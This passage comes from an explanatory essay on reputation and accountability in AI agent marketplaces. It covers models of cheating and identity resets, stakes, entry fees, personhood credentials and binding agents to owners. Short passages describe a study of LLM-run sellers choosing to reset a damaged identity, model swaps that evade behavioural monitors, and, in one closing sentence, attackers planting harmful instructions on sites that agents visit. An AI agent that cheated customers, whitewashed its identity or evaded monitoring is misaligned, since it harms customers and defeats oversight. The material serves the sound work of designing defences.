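Kalu and colleagues would keep a separate record for each version of an agent and, where possible, another for its operator. This would help with screening, because customers could see how the current version has behaved. But rated agents on Base had only about four ratings each, so splitting the ratings by version would leave customers almost nothing to judge by. Honest controllers would have to build up a new record each time they fixed a fault, and dishonest ones could escape complaints by changing a single line of instructions. Adding complaints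 to the controller's record as well would prevent that escape, but only if customers know who the controller is. On ERC-8004 they may see only the account that owns the agent, and the controller can open another.

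## When cheating and starting again pays

A controller who can open another account can either keep his agent honest and go on earning from its good reputation, or take whatever customers have entrusted to it and start again. In the running example, customers prepaid 50 each round no matter how long the seller's record was. Gatta and colleagues instead let customers entrust more to an agent with a better record, so the sum it could steal grows with its reputation.

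### The choice in each round

The model describes a record with two numbers between 0 and 1. The score, F, is how well customers rate the agent. The depth, M, is how much evidence backs the score, with recent dealings counting for more than old ones. Together they determine the volume, v, which is the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in one round. In the paper's numerical examples,

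v = √(F × M).

An agent with a perfect score and a depth of 0.04 therefore handles a fifth of the maximum volume.

In every round the agent either works honestly or cheats. An honest agent keeps a fee, f, on each unit of volume and decides how much to spend on good work, which raises its later score. A cheating agent takes a larger share, θ, of the volume. It then pays a direct cost, K, to re-enter the market and starts the next round under a new name with a small record. A payoff one round later counts β times as much as one today. β is closer to 1 for agents whose customers arrive more often, because their rounds are shorter.

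Honest work is worth

fv − cost of effort + β × (value of the record next round),

and cheating is worth

θv − K + β × (value of a new name).

The value of a record is the most the agent could earn from it in all later rounds, including by cheating at some later point.

A better record raises both sums, because the agent could steal more today but would also lose more fees by cheating. Suppose records change so slowly that an honest agent's volume stays constant. If θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06, one theft brings in as much as 11.7 rounds of fees. An agent with β at 0.9 values the fees from all its rounds, including the current one, as much as ten rounds of fees paid today, so a better record makes theft more tempting. With β at 0.95, those fees are worth twenty rounds, and a better record gives the agent more reason to stay honest. The same comparison explains the threshold of 0.8 for the seller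 in the running example, who can steal five rounds' worth of profit.

### A worked case

Gatta and colleagues derive an exact formula for the limit in which records don't change while an agent stays honest. Let θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and K = 0.05, and let a new name start with a volume of 0.01.

A new name has no reason to cheat. It could steal only 0.007, which doesn't cover the 0.05 for another restart, so it earns fees of 0.0006 a round. With β at 0.9, an established agent that stays honest earns 0.06v/0.1 = 0.6v in total. If it cheats, it gets

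0.7v − 0.05 + 9 × 0.0006 = 0.7v − 0.0446.

Cheating is the better choice when 0.1v exceeds 0.0446, that is, when the volume v is above about 0.45. An agent with a perfect score reaches that volume when its record has a fifth of the maximum depth. If β is 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2v and cheating is worth 0.7v − 0.0386, so honesty is always better. At full volume, cheating is better only when β is below about 0.91.

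By a continuity argument, the same conclusions hold when records change a little each round, except for agents close to the threshold. An agent with β at 0.9 would then work honestly while its record is small and steal once customers trust it with enough. Jin and Kato's eBay sellers of baseball cards behaved much like this. So did the administrators of Evolution, the largest darknet market of its time, where people traded anonymously and mostly illegally. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) describes how they controlled the accounts through which buyers and sellers paid. Traders knew the site for its stability and professionalism, but the administrators took the money in those accounts and shut the site down. Forum posts suggest that traders needed two or three days to realise. Honest sellers who moved to another market had to open new accounts and lost their ratings.

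The threshold of 0.45 assumes that the cheat pays 0.05 for a new name that brings him only 0.0054, when he would do better to quit. If he can take the money and leave, he gets 0.7v instead of 0.6v, so at a β of 0.9 he gains by cheating at any volume. A controller may have to buy the new name anyway, for example because he needs access to the same market for other business. But the formula still makes reputation look more effective than it is against someone who plans to leave the trade.

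In the other direction, the formula assumes that an agent's volume under a new name never grows. Suppose instead that the agent earns nothing at first but regains its old volume after some rounds. Even with β at 0.95, an agent at full volume then gains by cheating unless the recovery takes more than 15 rounds.

Customers in the model also don't consider the agent's incentives. They entrust more to it as its record improves, even past the point where it would rather steal. If they knew the numbers, they could cap the amount they entrust at 0.44. With β at 0.9, this cap would deter cheats who have to pay for a restart, but an agent that could have handled the full volume would lose more than half its fees.

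### Stakes

A *stake* is money that an agent deposits and forfeits if it cheats. In the model, the stake is a share κ of the volume *v*, so it rises as customers entrust more to the agent. Honest agents also bear a cost, because they can't use the money while it is locked up. If that costs *a* per unit each round, an honest agent earns (*f* − *a*κ)*v* a round, while an agent that cheats gets (θ − κ)*v* after losing its stake.

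With β at 0.9, a at 0.02 and a stake of 30%, honesty is worth 0.54v and cheating 0.4v − 0.045, so cheating never pays. A much smaller stake would also be enough.

| Stake as a share of volume | Volume above which cheating pays | Share of possible records at which cheating pays | Share of fees an honest agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 48% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 0.56 | 33% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.74 | 12% | 1.7% |
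| 7% | Never | 0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | Never | 0% | 10% |

These figures follow from the paper's formulas. The third column counts every combination of score and depth equally, so it doesn't predict how many agents would cheat. If nearly all agents had thin records, as on the ERC-8004 registries, few would be above the threshold.

Reputation provides most of the incentive to stay honest here. An agent that cared only about the current round would need a stake of about 60% to stay honest, compared with 7% for one that values its future at ten rounds. If an agent that cheats can quit without paying for a restart, the required stake rises from 7% to 12.5%.

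#### When locked-up money weakens a stake

A stake can also make honesty less attractive. An honest agent that always keeps 100 on deposit pays 100a every round, which is worth 100a/(1 − β) in total. A cheat loses the 100 once and avoids most of the later cost. If a is greater than 1 − β, the honest agent's total cost is more than the 100 the cheat loses, and a larger stake makes cheating more tempting.

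A stake reduces the advantage of honesty only if a, the cost of idle money per round, is more than 1 − β. With β at 0.9, that cost would have to be more than 0.1. With β at 0.99, a cost of 0.02 is enough. A stake of 30% then reduces the advantage of honesty at full volume from about 5.3 to about 5.0, so the agent is still far better off honest. This is typical of the model because it assumes that a is smaller than the fee. With a fee of 0.06, a can be more than 1 − β only if β is above 0.94, and reputation alone already keeps an agent that patient honest when records change slowly.

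Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens if the deposit costs more than the fee earns, because their assumptions rule it out. If idle money costs 0.02 a round, a deposit of three times the volume uses up the whole fee of 0.06, and honest agents would have no reason to join the market.

The cost depends on what the agent deposits and for how long. The paper recommends paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses. Such an asset must still be expensive to replace, or the threat of losing it won't deter cheating. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, gives the example of a $324,000 stake that costs the agent about $89 a day, or roughly 10% a year. At that rate, a cost of 2% a round corresponds to locking up the money for about ten weeks, while locking it up for an hour would cost almost nothing.

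#### Catching the cheat

In the model, every cheat forfeits the stake. To set the stake, *AgentCity* divides the value at risk by the probability of detection and by the share of the stake that a cheat loses, then triples the result as a safety margin. If a task is worth $1,000 and the system catches half of all cheats and takes their whole stake, the required stake is $2,000, or $6,000 with the margin. The formula doesn't count reputation as a deterrent, which is reasonable for agents that can drop their names for free but demanding for everyone else.

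Suppose that, in the worked case, customers always abandon a cheat's name, but the market can prove only half the thefts well enough to take the stake. The required stake then rises from 7% to 18%. If the market can prove fewer than about one in five, no stake is large enough, because honest agents pay more to keep their stakes in place than cheats expect to lose. If the market also wrongly takes an honest agent's stake in one round out of a hundred, the agent loses an average of another 1% of the stake per round, which raises the cost of holding it by half.

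Large stakes also exclude honest agents that don't have the money. *AgentCity* concludes that only agents with cheap capital, such as those run by institutions, could sensibly take its high-risk tasks. It proposes that small agents pool their deposits and share any losses, as small investors do when they jointly secure the Ethereum blockchain. But sharing the loss weakens the deterrent. If ten agents contribute equally to a stake of 30%, a member that cheats loses only 3%, less than the 7% needed to deter it. The pool would have to choose its members carefully or recover the money from the cheat.

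*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists three things an agent could put at risk, namely computing resources, payment held until the work is checked, and its public audit history. It leaves the detailed design to later work. In the model, the audit history is another record, so it deters only an agent that would lose something by changing its name. Holding payment in escrow reduces the share the agent can steal. In the worked case, cutting that share from 70% to 64% removes the temptation to cheat without any deposit. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, would provide such escrow on Ethereum and let an evaluator decide whether to release the payment or refund the customer. This protection depends on the evaluator and on whoever holds the money. The Evolution administrators also froze the escrow accounts when they left.

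When an agent can be copied, it matters how a market calculates the stake. With three copies sharing one stream of honest trade, as in the earlier example, a controller at full volume and a β of 0.95 gets about 2.1 by cheating with all three and 1.2 by being honest. A stake of about 33% on every pending payment would deter him. If the market bases the stake only on the agent's usual volume, deterring him would take a deposit of more than 140% of that volume.

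### What the numerical results add

The exact formula covers only records that barely change, so Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer. They divided the possible scores, depths and levels of effort into 300 steps each, then recalculated the value of every record until the values stopped changing. For each stake, they measured the share of records at which cheating is the agent's best choice.

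That share generally falls as the stake rises, and it is also smaller when agents care more about the future or when tying up money costs less. The results support distinguishing how tempting cheating is from whether it pays, since a costly deposit can make cheating more tempting for agents with good records without making it their best choice.

The full model also includes the cost of good work, which has no effect in the exact formula because the record there never changes, so effort can't improve it. Keeping a perfect score takes maximum effort, which costs 0.125 a round, but even at full volume the agent earns only 0.06 in fees. An agent that never steals would therefore still let its score slip. The paper proves that stakes never increase effort among agents that stay honest. A stake makes each unit of future business less profitable, so an agent gains less from improving its score to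 attract more business. A market that uses stakes to prevent theft may therefore get slightly worse work from its honest agents.

### A forced restart or a damaged name

So far, a cheat has always had to start again under a new name, but Gatta and colleagues also consider a cheat that keeps its old name with a lower score. They find that a forced restart deters cheating better, because an agent that keeps its name also keeps the depth of its record and part of its score. They prove this for cases where the damaged record is still better than a new one and each record has the same value under both rules. In the computer solution, where those values can differ, a forced restart also generally leaves fewer records at which cheating is worthwhile.

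The result depends on how mildly customers in the model react to theft. They treat it as one more bad rating, which barely moves the average. If each new rating has a weight of 10%, a rating of zero reduces the agent's volume by about 5%. If records barely change, an agent that keeps its name can steal every round and lose almost nothing. It gains 0.7v − 0.05 a round instead of 0.06v, so cheating pays at any volume above about 0.08, however much the agent cares about the future. This calculation still includes the 0.05 cost of a restart, which the agent doesn't need. Without that cost, it would gain by cheating at any volume.

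Real customers may be much less forgiving. Buyers in the running example shun a known cheat completely, so the seller would be better off with a new name, and forcing him to take one would not punish him.

The model also fixes in advance whether a cheat restarts or keeps its name. A real whitewasher can choose whichever is worth more, so it does at least as well as under either fixed rule. Suppose β is 0.95, new names never grow, and customers keep giving a known cheat some fraction of its former business. An agent that had to restart after cheating would stay honest at any volume. If it can keep its name instead, it gains by cheating whenever that fraction is above about 44%.

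A market therefore has to make it unattractive for a cheat either to keep the old name or to start again under a new one. A platform can ban the old name, and customers elsewhere can refuse to deal with it. Punishing the old name more harshly stops helping once the cheat would rather abandon it, so a new name also has to be expensive or slow to build up, either through an entry fee or because customers are wary of newcomers.

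*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) puts this choice to simulated sellers run by language models. Each seller is told that its reputation is badly damaged and must either reset its identity, which clears the negative reviews, or try to recover under its current name. The paper also asks whether the seller would cut its prices to gain a high score quickly, "potentially to leverage it later". That strategy is close to what the model predicts for an agent with β at 0.9. The answers are weak evidence of how an agent would act with real money, especially since the pricing question itself suggests the strategy.

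### A model without data

The model is untested on data. Gatta and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate how it works and leave the comparison with real agent markets to future research, so the 0.45 threshold and the 7% stake are not recommendations for an actual market.

Testing it would be difficult at present. Researchers would need to know how much more business an agent gets as its record improves, which means matching its feedback with its payments. Almost none of the feedback on the ERC-8004 registries includes the evidence needed to do that. The share an agent could steal is even harder to measure, because payment records don't show thefts that an agent could have committed but didn't.

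One prediction could be checked without those numbers. If agents discount the future heavily, a disproportionate share of thefts should come from those whose business has recently grown large. Evolution and the baseball card sellers fit that pattern, but people remember them because they ended in theft, so a proper test would also have to count the large sellers that stayed honest.

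## Entry fees, probation and one name per person

A market can discourage sellers from cheating and starting again by charging for every new name. In the running example, a seller earns 10 a round by honest work or 50 once by cheating, and weights the next round at 0.9. Suppose a new name costs 45. A cheat earns 40 more than an honest seller today but pays 45 in the next round, which he values at 40.5 today, so honesty is slightly better for him.

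An honest newcomer has to pay the 45 too, which leaves her with prospects worth 55. That is only slightly better than the 53 that six rounds of dues would have left her, because a new name still has to be worth about 44 less than an established one to deter cheats. The advantage of a fee is that someone receives the money, whereas dues in Friedman and Resnick's game destroy points.

A fee is also simpler to run than a stake, because nobody has to judge whether a seller cheated. But it only affects cheats who want to come back. To deter a controller whose three copies can collect 150 in one round, the fee would have to be above 155, and nobody would pay that for a name worth 100.

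### Who can afford the fee

Friedman and Resnick first consider sharing the entry fees among the players. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a fee of 1.11 points is enough to deter defection. One name in ten is new each round, so each player receives about 0.11 points a round and gets the whole fee back over an average stay of ten rounds. But these payments give people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and players who expect to leave soon will not recover the fee.

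The organiser could avoid both problems by keeping the fees or giving them to charity, but the fee then excludes people with less money. Suppose a given sum matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee must be 111 for a rich player to lose the necessary 1.11 points by starting again. A poor player can expect at most 10 points from her whole stay, so she won't pay that. If the fee is 10, the rich player loses only a tenth of a point. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best fee will often exclude some players and still fail to deter the richest. Controllers of AI agents probably differ in wealth at least as much as the players in this example.

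Schneider and Taudien (2024), in *Credit and Anonymity*, study account fees in a market for loans, where cheating means not repaying. Borrowers use accounts that don't reveal their owners, as on blockchain lending services. In each period, a borrower may meet a lender, who supplies goods on credit and expects payment at the end of the period. Lenders refuse accounts that have defaulted. Opening an account costs a fee κ, and accounts in good standing receive a payment τ out of the fees collected. A borrower who defaults keeps what he owes, b, but forgoes the payment and has to buy a new account. He therefore repays as long as

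b ≤ κ + τ.

If a tenth of borrowers leave each period, a fee of 90 funds a payment of 10 to each remaining account, and borrowers will repay debts of up to 100. A lower fee supports smaller loans, and if the fee is too high, nobody opens an account.

Schneider and Taudien also show that a fee can support more lending than free accounts, where defaulters lose only the credit limit they have built up. With their illustrative numbers, their formulas imply that the best fee lets every borrower get 85% of the ideal amount on credit. Under the best scheme with free accounts, even borrowers with a perfect record get only 58%, and beginners get less.

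The model ignores differences in people's ability to repay and assumes that everyone can raise the fee. A fee of 90 for a loan of 100 is a lot to ask of someone who needs credit, even if she pays it only once and can borrow many times. Schneider and Taudien mention wallets for digital money that cost $100 to $300 as existing examples of account fees, but those devices don't limit names, because one wallet can create as many addresses as its owner wants.

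### What a small hurdle costs

Having to create even a free account can put people off. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis, websites that their readers write together, on the hosting service Wikia. Each wiki began requiring an account to edit after previously letting people edit without one. They compared activity in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for each wiki's own trend.

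| Per week in a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that others later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that others kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The requirement prevented most of the bad edits, but a typical wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided. A measure of how much text survived later editing fell by 44%. The rise in new accounts is doubtful, because it disappears when Hill and Shaw leave out the largest wikis.

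People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer good edits, although the rule required nothing new of them. Hill and Shaw think edits by strangers, even poor ones, had prompted regular members to contribute.

Administrators may have introduced the rule during waves of vandalism that would have passed anyway, which would exaggerate the fall in bad edits. Results also varied between wikis, with good edits falling in 86 and rising in 50. Hill and Shaw don't claim that wikis that never made the change would have reacted the same way, but they cite similar results elsewhere. A citizen-science website, for example, received over 60% more contributions when volunteers didn't need an account.

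Sellers have more reason than wiki volunteers to put up with a sign-up form. Harm in a marketplace can also be harder to undo, since anyone can revert a bad edit in seconds but a buyer may never recover a stolen payment. A marketplace might reasonably accept losing six honest sales to prevent one large theft.

Time-consuming hurdles are a poor choice where the participants are programs. An agent can fill in a thousand forms, while the people the site wants to attract still give up. Friedman and Resnick already considered slow registration more wasteful than charging money, because nobody gains the time that newcomers lose.

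### Limiting what a new name can do

A market can also put new names on probation by limiting the size of their orders. In the running example, suppose a new seller can accept only a tenth of the usual business, so she earns 1 a round honestly or 5 by cheating. Seven rounds of probation are enough to keep established sellers honest. A new name is then worth about 53, much the same as under dues or a fee. Unlike a fee, the limit prevents sales that both sides wanted.

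The limit has to be tight. If new names could accept a fifth of the usual business, a cheat could make 10 a round by changing names every round, as much as an established honest seller earns. With a limit of a tenth, he would make only 5 a round, worth 50 in total, slightly less than he would get by completing probation honestly.

This assumes that he runs one name at a time. With ten names at a tenth of the business each, he can take 50 a round again. A fee slightly above 5 per name would remove that profit, since he would pay more for each name than he could steal with it. It would leave an honest newcomer with prospects worth about 48.

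Customers may not keep to such limits on their own. Schneider and Taudien found that lending collapses if each lender lends as much as the borrower would be willing to repay. Suppose every account either has a good record or is new. Both kinds of borrower lose the same thing by defaulting, the extra credit that a good record would bring in future. Lenders who lend as much as borrowers would repay therefore lend the same amount to both. But then a good record brings no extra credit, so borrowers lose nothing by defaulting and lenders can't expect repayment.

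Lenders therefore have to offer newcomers smaller loans than the newcomers would repay, although any single lender and borrower would both gain from a larger one. In Schneider and Taudien's model, lenders refuse larger requests because they expect borrowers to default on them. A platform could enforce a limit on loan size directly.

Schneider and Taudien also assume that a borrower meets at most one lender in each period. They note that a borrower who could reach unlimited lenders would open unlimited accounts, and lending would stop. They expect any cost of finding more lenders to prevent this, but for an AI agent that can contact thousands of lenders at once, that cost may be close to zero.

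### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick prefer to make names scarce without charging honest people. An intermediary gives each person at most one special name for each *arena*, such as a group of support forums or an auction site. People can still use ordinary names, but everyone distrusts those names. Anyone who uses the special name in effect promises not to come back as someone else, so others can trust her from the first round. In their game, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, for rich and poor players alike.

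The intermediary has to know who asks for a name so that it can limit each person to one. Friedman and Resnick use a technique called a blind signature to stop it from learning which name each person receives. They compare it to a letter sealed in an envelope with carbon paper. Ann writes her chosen name on the letter and signs the envelope with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.

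In the best-known digital version, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a public number n. The intermediary signs a name m, written as a number, by raising it to a secret power d. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to a public power e, which gives m again. To hide m, Ann picks a random number r and sends m × rᵉ instead. The intermediary signs that and returns

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r.

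Ann divides by r and has a valid signature on m.

For example, let n be 33, e be 3 and d be 7. Ann's name is 5 and she picks 2 as her random number. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The intermediary raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. Ann halves it and gets 14. Anyone can now check that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28, and can't work out her name from them because other names with other random numbers would also have produced 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

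The intermediary could still guess who owns a name that appears immediately after a request, so Ann should wait a random time before using hers. In a larger arena, a bad record follows a cheat to more places, but activities that people may want to keep separate are also linked. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a seller of sex toys who doesn't want to sell children's toys under the same name.

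A cheat can get a second name only by using someone else's real identity. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend theirs. If some people will rent theirs out, the rental price acts like an entry fee, except that an honest person with one name never pays it. In the running example, the rule deters a cheat from returning only if renting an identity costs him more than about 44.

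### Pseudonym parties and personhood credentials

A system of this kind needs a way to recognise a person who applies twice. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, rejected credit cards, phone numbers and passports because some people have several and others have none. Since everyone has exactly one body, they proposed "pseudonym parties" that take place everywhere on the same day each year. Everyone who attends gets a hand stamp, which takes days to wear off, and a paper certificate with a login. The certificate lets its holder open one account on each participating website, and the websites can't tell which of their accounts belong to the same person.

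The scheme requires no identification, but everyone has to trust the organisers, who could print extra certificates for themselves or reveal which accounts share a certificate. Ford and Strauss suggest that groups of organisers review one another's procedures, much as in elections. They expected costs to be similar to those of elections, which a United Nations study put at $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries.

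Websites could still admit people without certificates but make them wait, limit how often they post and bar them from voting. Certificate holders would skip this probation, because a website can shut out a misbehaving holder for the rest of the year.

That sanction weakens as the next party approaches. If a round in the running example lasts a month and buyers trust each year's new names at once, losing six months of trade deters a seller from cheating but losing five does not, so he would do best to cheat in the months just before the party.

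More recent schemes replace the party with official documents, scans or tests. World ID scans people's irises to make sure nobody registers twice. Idena, a blockchain project, asks all its members to solve puzzles in the same two-minute period, so that one person can't validate several accounts. This is the simultaneous test that Douceur described in 2002, and it works only as long as AI can't solve the puzzles.

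*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, examines ways for internet users to show that they are real people while protecting their privacy. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes a design that uses official identity data held in a digital wallet to give each person up to k identities per website in each period. The design excludes residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable device, and a state can stop someone from getting new identities by revoking their official identity.

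If a seller in the running example can have two names and buyers trust both immediately, he can cheat under one for 50 and then trade honestly under the other, for a total of 140 instead of 100. A marketplace that relies on records would therefore need to set k to one or put extra names on probation.

According to *Clear Human Web*, the design discourages renting but doesn't prevent it. An owner who rents out an identity gives up one of her k identities. The paper cites Ohlhaver and colleagues on earlier schemes as a warning that protection depends in practice on what an identity costs and who will sell one. A credential also doesn't show that a person is using the account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a holder could verify an account and then hand it over to an AI agent.

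### One agent per person

None of these tests can be used to count programs. A pseudonym party works because a person can't be in two places at once, but a program can run in thousands. As *Who is the 'I' in AI?* points out, agents have no biological basis for an identity, and their operators can fork them and run them at machine speed. A copy also holds whatever certificate the original had.

A limit on names therefore has to apply to the people behind the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one basic credential and tying all of that person's agents to it, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. Customers can then disregard any praise that one owner's agents give one another. Limiting each person to one agent would be less practical, because a shopkeeper could not use one agent to buy stock and another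 to answer customers.

The shared label doesn't have to reveal the owner's real name, because a one-time identifier for each market would be enough. An agent that replaced a disgraced one would carry the same label. The label would not show whether the owner had switched models or changed the agent's instructions. It would not stop an owner's three copies from all cheating in the same round unless the market also limited the total that one owner's agents could accept in advance.

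Companies run many agents, and a scheme that allows one name per person doesn't limit a company to one name. A firm with 500 employees could register its agents under 500 different credentials, and customers would take them for the agents of 500 independent owners.

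## Tying an agent's name to an accountable person or firm

A limit of one name per person restrains the controller of an AI agent only if complaints about the agent reach the controller's own record. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this link *identity binding*, which means checking who a person or firm is and then tying that identity to the agent or its actions. Number plates do much the same for cars. In both cases, strangers don't need to see the owner's name, because a register can hold it and release it only to people entitled to it.

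### From a person to a signed order

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes the ABCD framework, named after four kinds of evidence about an agent: an *algorithmic* description of its model, *behavioural* measurements, a *cryptographic* identity and a *delegation* from its owner. It illustrates the link between an agent and an accountable person with AgentX, which trades digital currencies for its owner, Alice.

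Alice and AgentX each have a secret key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. AgentX derives its identifier from its public key, so an impostor who copies the identifier can't sign as AgentX. Alice signs a certificate that allows AgentX to trade up to $50,000 for 30 days. When AgentX sends a signed order, a program on a blockchain checks that Alice owns AgentX, granted this permission and hasn't revoked it, and that the 30 days haven't run out. If any check fails, the program rejects the order.

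These checks identify Alice only by her key. To connect the key to a person, an issuer such as a bank or a government office has to examine her documents and sign a statement that the key is hers. If AgentX then cheats a customer, the customer can follow the signatures from the order to the certificate to Alice, and the market can add the complaint to her record.

| Step | Who signs | What the signature shows | What it leaves open |
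|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The issuer | The issuer accepted the holder of this key as Alice | How careful the check was, and whether Alice is acting for someone else |
| Delegation | Alice | Someone with Alice's key gave AgentX this permission | Whether a thief had the key |
| Order | AgentX | A program with AgentX's key sent the order | Which model, instructions or copy produced it |
| Complaint | The customer | Someone with the customer's key made the complaint | Whether the complaint is true, and whether Alice loses anything by it |

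### Permissions that others can check

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want websites to be able to check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed it to do what it is trying to do. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people give an app access to their calendar or sign in to one website with an account from another.

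One of their examples is booking a flight. A user could paste her card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but her money would depend on the agent obeying and on nobody tricking it. With delegation, the booking site stores the card and enforces the spending limit itself. Limits that both sides can see also help assign blame. If the agent orders forty tickets under a limit of two, the site could have refused the order. If the agent stays within its limits and still cheats someone, the complaint belongs on the user's record.

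South and colleagues would let an agent's user be identified by an email account, a stronger digital identity or a workplace account. The choice matters a lot for reputation because anyone can open another email account for free. A seller whose agents are linked only to an email address can therefore whitewash as easily as before.

Agents may also pass some of their authority to helpers. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, some systems use cryptography to prevent a helper from receiving more authority than the agent that hired it. That rule alone wouldn't stop AgentX from letting ten helpers spend $50,000 each. Bounded Agents, another system in the survey, also keeps a history and a budget, so it can reject forbidden combinations of actions. A third, VERA, lets a helper shared by several people keep working after one of them withdraws permission, as long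 as another independent permission remains valid. If the helper then cheats someone, the market has to identify whose permission it was using, or the complaint may go on the wrong person's record.

Withdrawing permission also takes time. In the ABCD example, a trade above $10,000 has to wait 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Alice therefore has about 44 blocks, or nine minutes, to notice a bad trade and stop it. The paper's proof treats any revocation sent during the wait as early enough, but the paper also notes that, in its example, one sent after 50 blocks might come too late. Smaller trades don't have to wait, so a faulty agent could make many of them before Alice reacts.

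### Why a key doesn't show which model is running

Alice can replace AgentX's model and keep the same key. The ABCD framework tries to expose this with its other two kinds of evidence. At registration, AgentX publishes a hash of its weights file, a short code that changes if the file changes. But outsiders can't check whether the registered file is the one running now, because the framework keeps the weights secret. An owner who pays to use a company's closed model doesn't have the weights, so they can't calculate the hash at all.

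The framework therefore looks for changes in behaviour. AgentX's response time has averaged 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the platform allows it to drift by up to three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the response time reaches 280 milliseconds, the platform sends Alice an alert.

The paper proves that this method detects a swap, but the proof assumes that the swap changes some measured behaviour by more than the permitted margin. The paper acknowledges that it is unknown whether real swaps do so, and suggests tracking more kinds of behaviour and setting the margins statistically. Response time is a particularly weak clue, because a controller who switches to a faster model can add a delay, and ordinary network trouble can cause false alarms. Some of the evidence may also come from logs that the agent signs itself. The signature shows that nobody altered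 the log afterwards, but the log may have been false from the start. The alert goes to Alice, so it protects her from an intruder but doesn't protect her customers if she makes the swap herself.

*Hardware attestation* is a more direct check. Some processors can load a program into a protected area, calculate a hash of it and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer who trusts the manufacturer can compare the signed hash with the hash of the registered program. The ABCD framework leaves out such hardware so that it can work on as many machines as possible.

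Attestation could stop Alice from secretly swapping the weights if the hash covers them. Customers would also need the hash to cover the agent's instructions, tools and memory, but then every honest repair would change it too. If AgentX sends its questions to a model at another company, the chip in Alice's computer can attest only to the program that forwards them. Similarly, the ABCD paper points out that SPIFFE, an industry standard for identifying programs in data centres, shows which machine or software package is running but not which weights.

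Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose BAID, a scheme that binds the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity on a blockchain. They measured the computing resources its proofs need in a prototype, but leave the cost of running it on a blockchain to later work.

Not knowing which model is running matters more for screening than for sanctioning, because complaints can cost Alice trade whichever model she uses.

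### Whose record should suffer

Putting complaints on the controller's record can deter misconduct that a permanent name for each agent would not. Suppose Alice runs three agents, each trading like the seller in the running example, and will retire one after this round. If each agent had a separate record, she would gain by letting that one cheat, because its record will soon be worthless.

If all three agents share Alice's record, cheating with one will drive customers away from the other two as well. Her best way to cheat is to use all three at once and collect 150. If she stays honest, she earns 210, with 10 from the agent she is retiring and 100 from each of the others. If she planned to retire two agents, honesty would earn her only 120, and she would do better to cheat with all three.

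The controller isn't always the right party to hold responsible. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developers and its deployer. Chan and colleagues add managers who review an agent's work and insurers who accept some responsibility. If a fault in the model harms customers of a thousand controllers, the developer's record should show it. Otherwise each controller will look unlucky and nobody will notice the shared cause.

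*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. This would be like identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also gives access to information about other 747s. An identifier could also link helper agents to the agent that created them, making it harder for a controller to hide a harmful job by dividing it among many helpers.

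### How much is in place in late 2026

Many of the technical parts already exist. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012, and the World Wide Web Consortium issued version 2.0 of its standard for signed digital credentials in May 2025. Microsoft and the European Commission have built identity systems on such credentials. The ABCD paper argues that developers could build its framework from such parts, but it presents a design and a worked example rather than a running system.

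Companies still lack common rules for using these parts with agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026, lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure its controls need. It distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that accept common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. Tying agents to an accountable party is easiest inside one organisation, which can keep a list of its own agents. Even so, Otsuka and colleagues found that many companies still run their agents on shared keys. A marketplace with common rules can refuse entry to agents without a verified owner, but nobody can make everyone on the open internet comply with such a rule.

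Chan and colleagues explain why adoption there may be slow. An identifier is useful only if others recognise it, and a website that also serves ordinary software can't easily demand one from every visitor, because that software doesn't have one. Chan and colleagues expect large platforms to lead, partly because platforms lose money to fake accounts. For example, US prosecutors say a man used AI-generated music and many fake accounts to defraud Spotify of millions of dollars.

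Some laws already help identify controllers. Banks have to check who their customers are, so an agent that pays through a bank account leaves a trail to the account holder. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues think identifiers could become part of how providers meet that duty. But a customer who is told only that she is dealing with an AI still doesn't know whose it is.

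### Anonymity and verified pseudonyms

Binding an agent's name to a person or firm requires somebody to hold personal information. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity, or even the threat of losing it, could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use leaked activity logs to learn which agents are worth targeting and which websites they visit, then plant harmful instructions on those sites.

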